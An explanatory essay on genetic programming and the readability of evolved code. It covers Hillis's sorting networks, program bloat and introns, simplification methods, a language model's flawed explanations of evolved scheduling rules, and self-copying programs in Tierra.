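# Whether engineers can understand and reuse code that evolved

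## How programs are evolved and what it means to understand one

Genetic programming is an evolutionary search for computer programs. A person supplies a fitness function, an automatic test that scores every program, and the computer varies and selects programs over many generations until one scores well enough. Alan Turing suggested the idea in 1950. Richard Forsyth evolved small programs to classify crime-scene evidence for the British Home Office in 1981, and the books that John Koza of Stanford published from 1992 onwards turned the method into a field. Evolved programs can work very well, but nobody designed them, so an engineer who has to maintain one, or wants to use part of it in another system, has no designer or design to consult.

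W. Daniel Hillis, the computer scientist behind the Connection Machine, an early computer with tens of thousands of processors, ran into this difficulty when he evolved programs to sort numbers. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview from October 2016, he recalled that they sorted much more efficiently than anything he could write himself. He could see every line of code but could not explain why that sequence of instructions sorted numbers perfectly. He told much the same story in *Close to the Singularity* (1995) about programs that put words into alphabetical order, and called the winner "an obscure, weird program". Neither account prints any of the programs, so readers cannot check the code themselves and have only the word of a very good programmer.

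### The evolutionary loop

The procedure in the 1995 account also serves as a description of genetic programming in general. It begins with an initial population of random programs; Hillis imagined asking the computer for a hundred million random sequences of instructions. The computer runs each program and scores how close it came to the wanted result. None of the random programs will alphabetize a list, but one may happen to put two words in the right order, and a fitness function that gives partial credit will rank it above the rest. In selection, the computer keeps the best scorers (the top 10 percent, in this version) as parents and deletes the others. Crossover combines parts of two parents, here by exchanging their subroutines, and mutation changes some part of one program at random. The offspring form the next generation, and the computer scores them in the same way. Each round took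 a few milliseconds, so it was practical to run hundreds of thousands of them.

One generation is small enough to work by hand. Suppose we want a program that takes a number x and returns 2, 5, 10 and 17 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. The fitness function adds up the errors on those four inputs, so a total of zero is perfect. The population consists of two expression trees, which are formulas laid out as hierarchies, with an operation at each branching point and an input or a constant at each leaf. Both trees have a plus sign at the top. Tree A has x · x on the left and x on the right, while Tree B has x on the left and x ÷ x on the right.

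Crossover swaps a branch of parent A with a branch of parent B, in this case the right-hand branch of each. Tree C is A with B's branch, and tree D is B with A's branch. Mutation then changes D's plus sign to a multiplication sign.

| Tree | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted output | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | |
| A: x · x + x | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| B: x + x ÷ x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
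| C: x · x + x ÷ x | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| D: x + x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| D after mutation: x · x | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 4 |

The computer has room for two survivors, so it keeps C and the mutated D and discards both parents. B was by far the worse parent, but it supplied the one fragment that A lacked. The computer selects programs by their total error, so the mutated D beats A even though D is wrong on every input and A was right on one.

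Real runs differ from this mainly in scale. According to Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), a journalist's book about evolved and self-organizing systems, Koza worked with populations of 500 to 10,000 trees and usually had a decent program after about 50 generations. Computer scientists had expected the method to fail because, in their experience, a random change to a working program broke it. Trees avoid part of that problem because every branch is a complete formula, so swapping branches always produces a program the computer can run. Over thousands of swaps, a few of the results are better than their parents.

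### Sorting networks and evolving tests

Hillis's best-documented experiment concerned sorting networks, which are simpler than general programs. A sorting network is a sequence of steps, each of which compares the items in two positions and exchanges them if they are in the wrong order. The sequence is the same whatever the data. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) looked for short networks that sort 16 items. R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson had found a network of 65 exchanges in 1962 and conjectured that it was the best possible. Others cut the number to 63, then to 62, and in 1969 Green reached 60.

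Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 networks, each with 60 to 120 exchanges, for up to 5,000 generations. He gave every network the same first 32 exchanges, which most of the best human designs share. A network's fitness was the percentage of sample lists it sorted correctly. The less fit half of the population left no offspring, crossover combined genetic material from neighbours on a grid, and mutation changed about one site in a thousand. The best evolved network had 65 exchanges, which only matched the 1962 network.

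Hillis identified two obstacles to evolving better networks. Populations settled on a fairly good network that they could not improve without first making it worse, and after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the scores no longer distinguished the better ones. He therefore let the tests evolve as well. A second population, the parasites, consisted of sets of 10 to 20 test lists, and each set scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. This favored tests that exposed flaws in common networks. These runs produced networks with as few as 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

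Retellings tend to confuse these networks with the instruction sequences that Hillis could not explain. In *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, another part of the 2016 Web of Stories interview, Hillis himself says that the sorting programs he had just described got much better once he evolved test cases against them. *Out of Control* has the parasite experiment start from random sequences of instructions, but reports a result one step short of the human record, which fits the 61-exchange network. Perhaps Hillis used the same technique on both, or perhaps the two projects have merged in memory. The published figures are for the networks, while the remark about seeing every line and understanding nothing refers to the instruction sequences. The difference matters because a network has no loops or conditional jumps, so anyone can trace it by hand.

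### The forms an evolved program can take

How easy an evolved program is to read depends a good deal on how programs are represented during evolution. The formula x² + 1, which was enough to solve the example above, can be represented as an expression tree with a plus sign above a product and a constant. A person can read such a tree as ordinary algebra if it is small. Koza's trees were in Lisp, a programming language that writes programs as nested formulas.

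Other systems evolve a list of register instructions, where a register is a numbered slot that holds one value. The same program might be "r1 = r0 × r0" followed by "r1 = r1 + 1". Each line is simple, but the meaning of r1 changes from line to line, so the reader of a long list has to keep track of what every slot contains at each step. A mutation near the top can also change what all the later lines do. Hillis's sorting programs were presumably similar, since he refers to sequences of instructions.

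Evolution can also work directly on machine code, the numbers that a processor executes. The commercial system Discipulus did this for speed. On an Intel-type processor with x in the main register, x² + 1 is the six bytes 0F AF C0 83 C0 01. A disassembler can turn these back into instructions, but it can't supply the names and comments a programmer would have written, because evolved code never had them.

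A fourth form evolves a set of edits to an existing program, such as deleting one line or copying another further down. The edits may be very short and sit among thousands of lines of human-written code with sensible names. But their effect depends entirely on that code, so a reader must understand the original program to understand the change.

Most recently, large language models have written the variants in ordinary programming languages such as Python. Their code has meaningful variable names, conventional layout and often comments, so it looks like a colleague wrote it. The fitness function still scores a program only by running it, so a comment can be wrong about what the code does without lowering the program's score.

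### Why selection does not favour clear code

Tree C in the example contains x ÷ x where a programmer would write 1. If the plain version, x · x + 1, had appeared in the same generation, it would also have scored zero errors, so selection would not have favoured it. Selection acts only on differences in score, so anything the fitness function doesn't measure, such as clarity, economy or behaviour on untested inputs, can drift in any direction.

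Koza's program for the two-spirals problem shows how hard an evolved program can be to read. The task was to decide which of two intertwined spirals each of about 200 points lay on. According to Kelly's *Out of Control*, Koza started with 10,000 random formulas, left the machine running while he was on vacation, and returned to a program that classified every point correctly. Kelly prints all of it, some fifteen lines of nested sines, divisions and comparisons, and calls it incomprehensible even to a mathematician. A few of its oddities can be understood on inspection. In two places the program divides y by y, which always gives 1 in Koza's system. In five places it adds −0.12499994 to −0.15999997, when a single constant would have done. One long fragment occurs twice almost word for word, as one would expect if crossover had copied a useful branch into a tree that already had it. None of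 this lowered the program's score. Kelly adds that a high-school student could describe the two spirals in one line, which is probably true but not quite fair, since the program had to tell points apart and not merely draw the curves.

An experimenter can include simplicity in the score. *On the Performance of Different Genetic Programming Approaches for the SORTING Problem* describes two common ways to do this. One is to prefer the less complex of two equally good programs. The other is to treat quality and complexity as separate goals and keep the programs that offer the best trade-offs between them. According to Kelly, Koza found that pressure towards short programs from the start of a run gave simple but mediocre solutions, and that it worked better to let the search find a working program first and then shorten it. Koza did not care much for parsimony either way, and called it a "human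 esthetic".

Besides, length is only a stand-in for clarity. Selecting for shorter programs reduces bloat, the growth of programs without a matching gain in fitness, and introns, the code that has no effect on the output. It doesn't make short, obscure code easier to understand. The 61-exchange network has almost no unnecessary exchanges, but its list of 61 pairs of positions doesn't explain why it sorts. No one has a fitness function that measures whether a person would understand a program, unless a person does the scoring, and a person cannot score ten thousand programs in every generation.

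### Readable, interpretable and reusable

Code is readable if a programmer can follow its individual statements, and Hillis said he could do this with his programs. Code is interpretable if a person can correctly predict and explain its behaviour from reading it, and his programs were not interpretable in this sense.

Research on machine learning has a similar definition. In *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo (2016) count a method as interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The word "efficiently" matters because anybody with enough patience can predict what a program will do by executing it on paper, so without that word every readable program would count as interpretable.

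For the sorting programs, though, prediction alone is too weak a test. Anyone who knows the task can predict, without reading the code, that a correct sorting program will return the same numbers in order. Hillis lacked an explanation of why these instructions sort the numbers. An engineer could use such an explanation to work out which lines are safe to change and which inputs might make the program fail. The definition of interpretable used here therefore requires explanation as well as prediction, and requires that both come from the code.

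Hillis doubts that such an account always exists. In Web of Stories he suggests that people understand things by turning them into chains of cause and effect, and that some working systems may be too tangled to explain this way. His example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know each of its few hundred neurons and how they connect, but he says they still cannot explain how the animal works. His book *The Pattern on the Stone*, as excerpted in xxleyi's *The Patterns on Stone 摘抄* (2016), gives a reason. Engineers cope with complexity by dividing a system into parts whose functions and connections they have specified, and an evolved object need not have parts of that kind. This worry is reasonable for brains, but less clearly so for small programs. Koza went back through the ancestors of the two-spirals formula and eventually worked out how it tackled the problem, which counts against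 extending the worry to such programs. Hillis's evidence bears only on whether anyone has explained a system, not on whether anyone could.

Code is reusable if it can work safely in another system, and it doesn't strictly need to be readable or interpretable to do so. Programmers regularly call library routines without reading them. Hillis goes further, arguing in the excerpts xxleyi made that nervousness about evolved software rests on false assumptions, since no single person completely understands a complex operating system and passengers trust a human pilot without knowing how the pilot's brain works. If an airplane's safety depended on sorting numbers, he would rather rely on an evolved sorting program than on one written by a team of programmers, because the evolved one comes from a long line of programs that survived.

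The operating system is a weak comparison because, as Hillis himself points out, somebody understands each part and can repair it when it fails, even though no one person understands the whole. The evolved programs that survived did so on particular tests. Tree C scored perfectly on the inputs 1 to 4, but given x = 0 it divides zero by zero, which crashes it in most programming languages. An engineer can spot this fault by glancing at the code, because C is both readable and interpretable, but the four original tests would never have revealed it. When no one can interpret a program, an engineer has only the tests to rely on, so they must cover the conditions of the new system as well as those of the old one.

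Engineers can sometimes reuse an evolved program without understanding it. Hillis could fully check an evolved sorting network for 16 items with 2¹⁶ (65,536) tests, because a network that correctly orders every list of zeros and ones will correctly order any list. An engineer can then build the network into a circuit without knowing why it works, but it won't help them design one for 32 items. Bose and Nelson's network is longer, but it came from a general method that can produce networks of other sizes.

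## Why evolved programs fill with code that does nothing

Most evolved programs are far more wasteful than Hillis's 61-exchange sorting network, so anyone trying to understand one must first find the parts that do something. In classical genetic programming, those parts can make up less than one percent of the code.

### How large the programs grew

Most of the measurements come from William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London. Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria, which had run for more than 60,000 generations, prompted him to ask what genetic programming would do over a similar span. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved trees for the 6-multiplexer, a function with six binary inputs, two of which select one of the other four as the output. The trees could use only the operations AND, OR, and their negations, NAND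 and NOR. Each generation had 500 trees, and crossover was the only source of variation. The fitness function tested each tree on all 64 possible inputs, so any tree with a full score was correct.

In a typical run, every tree had a full score by generation 312. The trees kept growing, and the run ended at generation 5,355, when crossover produced a tree over the million-node limit. Langdon dissected one tree from generation 400 and found that only 111 of its 15,495 instructions could affect the output. A tree from generation 500 had 141 working instructions out of 16,831. By generation 4,000, the trees with full scores ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but all the working code in the population fitted into 721 positions around the root. Almost every tree shared the same 82 of those positions.

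Without a size limit, the trees grew much larger. In ten further runs, with populations of 50 and up to 100,000 generations, the largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, moved from logic to arithmetic and evolved approximations to x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. A person can write this polynomial as x·x·(x−1)·(x−1)·(x+1)·(x+1), a tree of 19 nodes. All ten of their populations of 4,000 trees reached a limit of 15 million nodes before generation 10,000, and populations of 48 trees, which ran for up to a million generations, produced trees of almost 400 million nodes. Some of this growth was useful, since the approximations kept improving in more than a thousand ever smaller steps. In Langdon and Banzhaf (2022), *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic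 Programming*, the largest program had over two billion instructions and a depth of 20,000.

Programs written as lists of register instructions grow too. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved a population for 100,000 generations to predict a chaotic time series, which produced programs of four million instructions.

### Competing explanations of bloat

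Langdon traces the idea that useless code protects useful code to Andrew Singleton. Crossover cuts a tree at a random place. If nearly all of the tree is useless, nearly all cuts miss the useful part and the child keeps its parent's score. A large tree would then have more successful children than a small one that computes the same thing.

Langdon's multiplexer runs support this, although the protection was not quite what people had assumed. Much of it came from what he calls constants, subtrees that give the same output on every test. For instance, x AND (x NAND x) is always 0. If such a subtree feeds another AND, that AND also returns 0, and its other branch is an intron in the strict sense because no change to that branch can alter the output. A change to the code below the constant could stop it being constant, but this seldom happened. During the 500 generations after generation 312,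 99.6 percent of crossovers altered only code below a constant. They produced roughly 498 children in an average generation, and about two of these lost their full score. The other two or so crossovers per generation produced 0.8 failures between them, so a crossover that changed the working code was about a hundred times as likely to do damage as one that changed only code below a constant. Size also mattered, since in 90 percent of failures the parent that supplied the child's root was smaller than average.

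There is also some evidence that introns help the search itself. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* summarises earlier experiments in which removing introns from every generation made genetic programming perform significantly worse, supposedly because introns offer protection from crossover. But *A Probabilistic Linear Genetic Programming with Stochastic Context-Free Grammar* (2017) uses mutations that change only working code, because earlier reports had found that this performed best. Introns cannot shield anything from those mutations. Perhaps they are more useful as a stock of spare code that later changes can activate, which is lost when introns are removed but kept when mutations change only working code.

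Langdon and Riccardo Poli proposed instead that programs grow because long correct programs vastly outnumber short ones, so a search that wanders among correct programs will mostly find long ones. The number of possible programs rises steeply with length. With the multiplexer's six inputs and four operations, there are 144 possible trees with one operation, 6,912 with two and 414,720 with three. Beyond a certain length, the proportion of programs that compute any particular function hardly changes, so the number of correct programs rises steeply too. Researchers have confirmed this stable proportion by experiment and proved it for some kinds of program, including trees and loop-free machine code. The abundance of long correct programs explains why there is so much room for growth, but not what causes it. When Langdon switched selection off, average tree size drifted up and down with no steady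 increase.

Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed crossover bias in 2007 to explain why programs grow. Swapping branches adds as much code as it removes on average, so crossover alone doesn't change the mean size. But it produces many tiny programs and a few very large ones. Tiny programs can't solve most problems, so selection discards them and the mean rises. This explanation doesn't depend on introns. Langdon compared his trees with the distribution of sizes that crossover alone should produce. The peak and the extremes fitted fairly well, but too many trees had similar sizes.

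Both protection and crossover bias predict that failures will come mostly from small trees, so Langdon's 90 percent fits either explanation. Protection seems the better explanation late in a run. A tree of 843 nodes could still get a full score in generation 4,000, which suggests that small trees were large enough to hold a solution and failed because crossover had damaged it. Crossover bias may matter more early on, when many trees are too small. Terence Soule and James Foster had also pointed out that useless subtrees tend to be small, so a harmless crossover tends to replace a small branch with a larger one. Langdon saw a similar pattern, with 3,428 of 6,695 failed children smaller than their root parent and only 2,018 larger, but he found that the difference in size between the parents mattered far more.

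### The size equation and penalties on length

Any of these explanations has to be compatible with a simple equation for the mean size of the programs in a population:

expected change in mean size = covariance of size and fitness ÷ mean fitness

Suppose the computer chooses programs as parents with probability proportional to their fitness, where higher scores are better. The expected size of a parent is then the average of size × fitness, divided by mean fitness. Subtracting the current mean size leaves the average of size × fitness minus the product of mean size and mean fitness, all divided by mean fitness. The numerator is the covariance of size and fitness.

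The step from parents to children requires symmetric crossover, in which neither parent has a special role in the choice of cutting points, so that children have the same mean size as their parents. It also requires that no mutation tends to lengthen or shorten programs and that no size limit blocks some of the children. The result is an expectation for one generation, and a real population will fluctuate around it. Langdon's runs chose parents by tournament, taking the best of seven random trees, so the covariance form doesn't apply to them exactly. The more general rule still applies, which is that the expected mean size of the next generation equals the expected mean size of the trees selected as parents.

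The equation implies that mean program size can rise only if larger programs have a fitness advantage, but it doesn't explain why they have one. An experimenter can remove the advantage by subtracting a penalty c from fitness for every instruction, which lowers the covariance of size and fitness by c times the variance of size. Growth should stop when c equals the original covariance divided by the variance of size. Poli and McPhee set the penalty this way in *Parsimony pressure made easy*.

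| Program | Size | Fitness | Fitness with c = 0.05 | Fitness with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Q | 20 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| R | 30 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Expected mean size of the next generation | | 20.7 | 20.0 | 18.9 |

The current mean program size is 20 instructions. Without a penalty on size, the mean should rise to 20.7, because R is fitter than P. The covariance between size and fitness is 10/3 and the variance in size is 200/3. Their ratio is 0.05, so a penalty of 0.05 per instruction should hold the mean at 20, and a penalty of 0.1 should make the programs shrink. Q is the best program in all three cases. The right penalty changes from one generation to the next, so a fixed penalty that works early may be too strong later.

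Too strong a penalty on size can ruin a run. Soule and Foster (1998) found that size penalties often lowered average performance because some populations failed outright, while others did well. A possible cause appears in the long runs. According to Langdon, a population of only tiny trees cannot easily produce larger ones, since crossover has only tiny branches to swap. Even without a penalty, one of the 48-tree populations that Langdon and Banzhaf ran ended with more than 90 percent of its trees at five nodes.

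Bloat may also limit itself. Once every tree has the same fitness, the covariance between size and fitness is zero, and size should vary at random. Langdon reasoned that trees keep growing only while crossover damages the working code of at least one child per generation, so the limit is roughly the population size times the size of the working code. For 500 trees with an average of 497 working instructions, that is about 250,000 nodes. For populations of 50 he expected about 25,000, and the median of the mean sizes across ten runs was 42,507, which is the right order of magnitude. But only two of those ten runs solved the problem, so he had to use the figure for working code from the larger populations.

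### Removing structural introns

A program that is already bloated needs cleaning before anyone tries to read it. Lists of register instructions are easy to clean because much of their useless code consists of structural introns, instructions that write to a register no later working instruction reads. Chance alone produces a lot of these. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) calculates what share of the possible instructions would be introns at each position in a program. With four registers and one output, three quarters of the possible instructions on the last line are introns because they write to a register other than the output. On earlier lines, where two registers matter, the share is half. Language models also leave unused lines in programs, for example in an evolved rule for packing items into bins.

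Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf, who wrote the 2007 book *Linear Genetic Programming*, made removing lines that do nothing a routine part of the method. The procedure goes through the program from the last line to the first and keeps a list of the registers whose values matter, starting with only the output register. If a line writes to a register on the list, the procedure keeps the line, takes that register off the list and then adds the registers the line reads. Otherwise, it removes the line and leaves the list unchanged.

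Take a program with inputs r1 and r2 and output r0:

| Line, in the order of the pass | Needed after the line | Decision | Needed before the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: r0 = r0 × r2 | r0 | keep | r0, r2 |
| 3: r4 = r3 − r0 | r0, r2 | drop | r0, r2 |
| 2: r0 = r1 + r2 | r0, r2 | keep | r1, r2 |
| 1: r3 = r1 × r1 | r1, r2 | drop | r1, r2 |

Lines 2 and 4 remain, and the program computes (r1 + r2) × r2. The direction of the pass matters because someone reading downwards would see line 3 use the result of line 1 and conclude that line 1 is needed, whereas the backward pass discards line 3 before it reaches line 1.

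For a program without loops or jumps, one pass is enough, and the shorter program gives the same output for every input as long as the discarded instructions only write to their registers. Linear systems usually clean only a copy, to save time when running the tests, and leave the original in the population, so discarded lines can still become useful later. If a mutation changed line 4 to r0 = r4 × r2, lines 1 and 3 would both be working code again.

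### Introns that survive the pass

Suppose the program had two more lines at the end, r4 = r1 − r1 and r0 = r0 + r4. They add zero to the answer, but the backward pass keeps both. The last line writes to the output register and reads r4, so the line that computes r4 appears necessary. The pass misses introns of this kind, called semantic introns, because it tracks which registers an instruction uses but doesn't check the values they hold.

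Trees have only this kind, because every branch feeds the operation above it and so appears to be in use. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) likewise describes bloat as mainly structural in linear programs and mostly semantic in trees, and adds that large trees can be impossible to interpret by inspection. Algebraic rules help with the simple cases. A simplifier with the rules x − x = 0 and y + 0 = y will delete the two extra lines. But a program can also compute zero as (r1 + r2)² − r1² − 2r1r2 − r2², and any list of rules will miss some expressions that equal zero.

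In a language with unrestricted loops, no procedure can find every intron. We can take any program P that doesn't touch the output register and add a final line that sets the output to 1. If P stops, the last line runs and affects the output. If P runs forever, the line never runs, so it is an intron. A procedure that always recognised introns could therefore tell whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

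In a program without loops, it is always possible to determine whether a piece of code does nothing, but doing so can take a lot of computation. Langdon could identify the useless code in his multiplexer trees because six binary inputs have only 64 combinations. Sixty-four binary inputs would have about 18 billion billion. The polynomial's 48 test points are only a sample of its possible inputs, so code that has no effect at those points may well have one elsewhere.

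### Deleting code and rerunning the tests

A cruder method is to delete some code at random, rerun the tests and keep the deletion if no result changes. *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* (Spector and Helmuth, 2014) treated unnecessary code as a burden on whoever has to interpret and maintain a program. Push is a language designed for genetic programming. Its instructions take their arguments from stacks of stored values and do nothing if the stack they need is empty, so a Push program still runs after any deletion. Engineers cut an evolved patch down to its necessary edits in much the same way.

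Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues tested automatic simplification on 24 problems from introductory programming courses (*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, 2017). They took evolved programs that passed every training test and simplified each one 100 times with each of five variants of the procedure. Each simplification took 10,000 steps, about as much computation as evolving a population of 1,000 for ten generations. On most problems, the programs shrank to half their original size or less.

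Surprisingly, many of the programs also worked better after simplification. The share that passed a second set of tests, not used during evolution, rose from 65 to 76 percent. Of the roughly 156,000 simplified versions of programs that had failed these tests, 53,787 passed. Of the 293,000 simplified versions of programs that had passed, 3,735 failed, a little over one percent.

Removing true introns couldn't have caused this improvement, since a true intron has no effect on any input. Trial deletion preserves only the results on the training tests, so it also removes code that affects only other inputs. Much of that code was evidently harmful. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that large programs contain ad hoc pieces that fit particular tests and miss the underlying problem. Versions with a final size below about 25 were much more likely to improve, while those that stayed large usually kept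 failing. They call this a correlation that may not be causal, and a program that has really solved the problem may need less of its code.

Some cases were much worse than the one percent suggests. On a problem called Double Letters, simplification did no harm to five of the six evolved programs. It often broke the sixth, and for one variant only 37 of its 100 simplified versions still passed the unseen tests. An engineer who wants to reuse a program should therefore retest it after simplifying it, on inputs used in neither evolution nor simplification.

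Trial deletion can also get stuck. If one instruction adds 1 and a later one subtracts it, the two must be deleted together, because deleting either alone changes the result. To get around this, some of the five variants removed up to four items at a time and occasionally restored an earlier deletion, but the variants' results differed little. In Push, an instruction can also matter without being run. Some evolved programs use the number of instructions waiting on a stack as a constant and never run those instructions. Deleting one changes the constant, but replacing it with an instruction that does nothing has no effect.

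PushGP, the system that evolved these programs, doesn't generally produce ever larger programs. The experiment is therefore about unnecessary code, and doesn't show how well trial deletion would work against bloat on Langdon's scale. Ten thousand random deletions would remove very little of a tree of 400 million nodes.

### Asking a language model to explain the code

Simplifying a program makes it shorter, but the reader still has to work out what it does. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) used a language model to explain evolved programs. Their programs are scheduling rules for a simulated factory with ten machines. Each rule is a formula that scores the available choices from quantities such as processing time, queue length and the importance of a job. Their system, also called EvoSpeak, uses the language model, which they call ChatGPT 4.0, at two stages. Before evolution, the model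 analyzes existing rules and writes a starting population, and after evolution it describes the best rule in plain language.

The starting populations helped in three of six tests with a single objective, where the final schedules were significantly better than those of ordinary genetic programming. The other three tests found no significant difference. But good schedules are not evidence that the explanations are correct. Xu and colleagues say they will assess the explanations for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the rule's logic, but they report no ratings, no study with readers and no test of the explanations against what the rules do. The only sample of the model's commentary they print comes from the stage before evolution.

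A reader can find errors in that sample by comparing it with the formulas. The model classifies one rule under slack and due dates (slack is the time a job has to spare), and its description lists slack and transport times as inputs. The formula does contain transport time, along with processing times, queue lengths and the number of operations remaining, but it contains neither slack nor the due date. Changing a job's slack would have exposed the mistake, because the score would have stayed the same.

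The model's commentary describes a second rule as a balance of waiting time, job weight and remaining work. It omits that the rule twice subtracts the number of operations in the queue from itself, which always gives zero. In one place the rule adds this zero to another term, a textbook semantic intron. In the other it takes the smaller of zero and a product that includes the machine's waiting time minus the job's weight. The rest of the product is positive, so waiting time affects the result only while it is below the weight, which is 1, 2 or 4 in the simulation. Once a machine has been idle for more than four time units, further waiting doesn't change this fragment's score, though an operation in this factory takes between about 7 and 100 units. Waiting time appears nowhere else in the rule, so it is misleading at best to say that the rule balances waiting time against other factors.

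Two wrong descriptions in one sample aren't enough to tell how often the model is wrong, and explanations of the final rules might be better. But a fluent explanation can be wrong in ways that someone could discover with a few minutes of algebra. Simplifying the rules first would have removed one of the zeros and made the effect of the other much easier to see.

### What remains once the dead code is gone

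Even removing all the code that does nothing wouldn't make the working code clear. A person can build the 6-multiplexer from three copies of one small selector. Two of them use the first address bit to choose one input from each pair, and the third uses the second address bit to choose between the two results. With each selector made of four NANDs, the whole tree has 25 nodes. From this description, a reader can see why the tree works and how to extend it to eight data inputs. Langdon's tree from generation 400 still had 111 working nodes, more than four times as many, and he doesn't explain how they choose the right input. This working core barely changed within a run for thousands of generations, but its details differed between runs, so a full explanation of one core might not apply to another.

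In linear programs, the boundary between working and useless code can be unclear. Langdon's 2026 runs produced long programs in which almost all the instructions shuffled information between registers without losing any, but could not be reversed one by one. Some of this shuffling may lie on the path to the output, in which case the backward pass has to keep it, even though a much shorter program could do without it. To shorten such code, someone has to understand what a whole stretch of instructions does and replace it with a shorter one that does the same thing.

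## Tracing ancestry and disabling instructions in Tierra and Avida

A reader can use two standard methods from biology to explain the working code that remains. One is to trace a feature back through its ancestors, and the other is to disable one part at a time and see what stops working. Both suit programs well because a computer can record every birth and rerun any saved program.

### Self-copying programs in Tierra

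*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer in which machine-code programs copy themselves. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, gave Tierra no fitness function. The programs share a memory of 60,000 instructions and take turns on the processor. Once the memory is about 80 percent full, the system starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, but it deletes programs that cause many errors sooner. A program leaves descendants only if it copies itself before the system deletes it. Mutations come from occasional bit flips in memory and more frequent ones during copying.

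Tierran programs locate code by matching patterns instead of using numerical addresses. Each jump or call comes with a template, a short pattern made of two kinds of no-operation instruction, written here as 0 and 1. The processor looks for the nearest complementary pattern and continues from there, so a call with the template 0011 goes to code marked 1100. The search can run past the program's own boundary, so a program can run its neighbours' code, although it can't overwrite that code as programs in the game Core War can.

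Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are no-operations that form templates. It finds the templates at its beginning (1111) and end (1110) and subtracts their addresses to get its own length. It then requests a block of memory of that length and calls a procedure, marked by the template 1100, that copies the program into the block one instruction at a time. A divide instruction turns the copy into a separate program, and the ancestor goes back to request another block. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one 813, since the ancestor measures itself only once.

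Hillis and Koza started from random code, but Ray started Tierra with a program he understood exactly. He could therefore explain a descendant by describing how it differed from that program.

### Parasites that run a neighbour's code

A single bit flip in instruction 42 can produce a parasite by changing the copy procedure's template from 1100 to 1110, which is also the pattern for the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only the first 45 to its offspring, which Ray named 0045aaa and which therefore has no copy procedure. When the offspring calls that procedure, the processor finds no match in the offspring's own code. If an ancestor lies within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the processor runs the ancestor's copy procedure instead. The parasite does not directly harm the ancestor, but the two now compete for memory.

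Ray could work this out because Tierra saved new genotypes that reproduced, each with the name of its immediate ancestor and a count of the instructions and errors in its first two reproductions. As he points out in *Out of Control*, he could collect this data without disturbing the programs. He then put saved programs into fresh memories, alone or in mixtures, with mutation switched off. The parasite could reproduce among ancestors but not alone. When ancestors became scarce, most of the parasites' calls failed and the parasites died off, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

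An engineer who tested 0045aaa only in its original surroundings would conclude that it copies itself, but in an empty memory it does nothing useful. Reading the code would reveal this problem, since it contains a call with no matching template. Other dependencies are harder to see. Ray also found an 80-instruction descendant, a hyper-parasite, that differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When its copy procedure finishes, it jumps to the hyper-parasite's own main loop instead of returning to the caller, and the hyper-parasite measures itself again after every copy. If a parasite calls this procedure, the parasite's processor ends up with the hyper-parasite's address and length in its registers and makes hyper-parasites from then on, even though the parasite's own code has not changed.

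Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left communities of closely related programs. Some of these evolved into programs of 61 instructions that reproduce only next to a similar program. Such a program jumps to a template at the end of the neighbour before it in memory. Execution then runs past the end of that neighbour and back into the beginning of the original program. These programs are 24 percent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three instructions instead of four. Ray suggests that using each other's templates helps them manage with so few template patterns. Because they became shorter partly by relying on code outside themselves, a short routine produced by selection or a simplifier may also depend on outside code.

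Ray also split the ancestor by hand. Both halves kept the code that measures the program, but one had the main loop and the other had the copy procedure. They could reproduce only when they were together.

Even with complete records, Ray could not explain everything. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted 0045aaa, but one of its direct descendants, with 51 instructions, could live among them. In this descendant, seven new instructions had replaced one old one. Ray could not say where the new instructions came from and inferred only that they somehow got around the resistance. Within several days his system had saved more than 29,000 self-copying genotypes, far more than anyone could study in this way.

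### Shorter and faster copying

Selection for speed also changed the copying code. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, in 146 steps instead of 839. Most of the gain came from having less to copy, but the number of steps per instruction also fell, from about 10.5 to 6.6.

Other programs became faster by adding code. Each pass through the ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction, reduces a counter, checks whether the counter has reached zero, advances two addresses and jumps back. Some descendants copied two or three instructions per pass, so they checked and jumped less often. Programmers call this loop unrolling, and anyone who knows the technique can recognize it in evolved code. However, a loop that copies three instructions per pass and checks the counter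 only once will stop in the right place only when the total is a multiple of three. This fault would never show up in an evolved program whose own length is a multiple of three.

In one run, programs lost the template that marked their end. They instead calculated their length by doubling the distance from their beginning to a template in the middle. This method is easy to follow once someone has noticed it, but a maintainer who inserted an instruction in the first half would make the program miscalculate its length.

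### Rewards for logic functions in Avida

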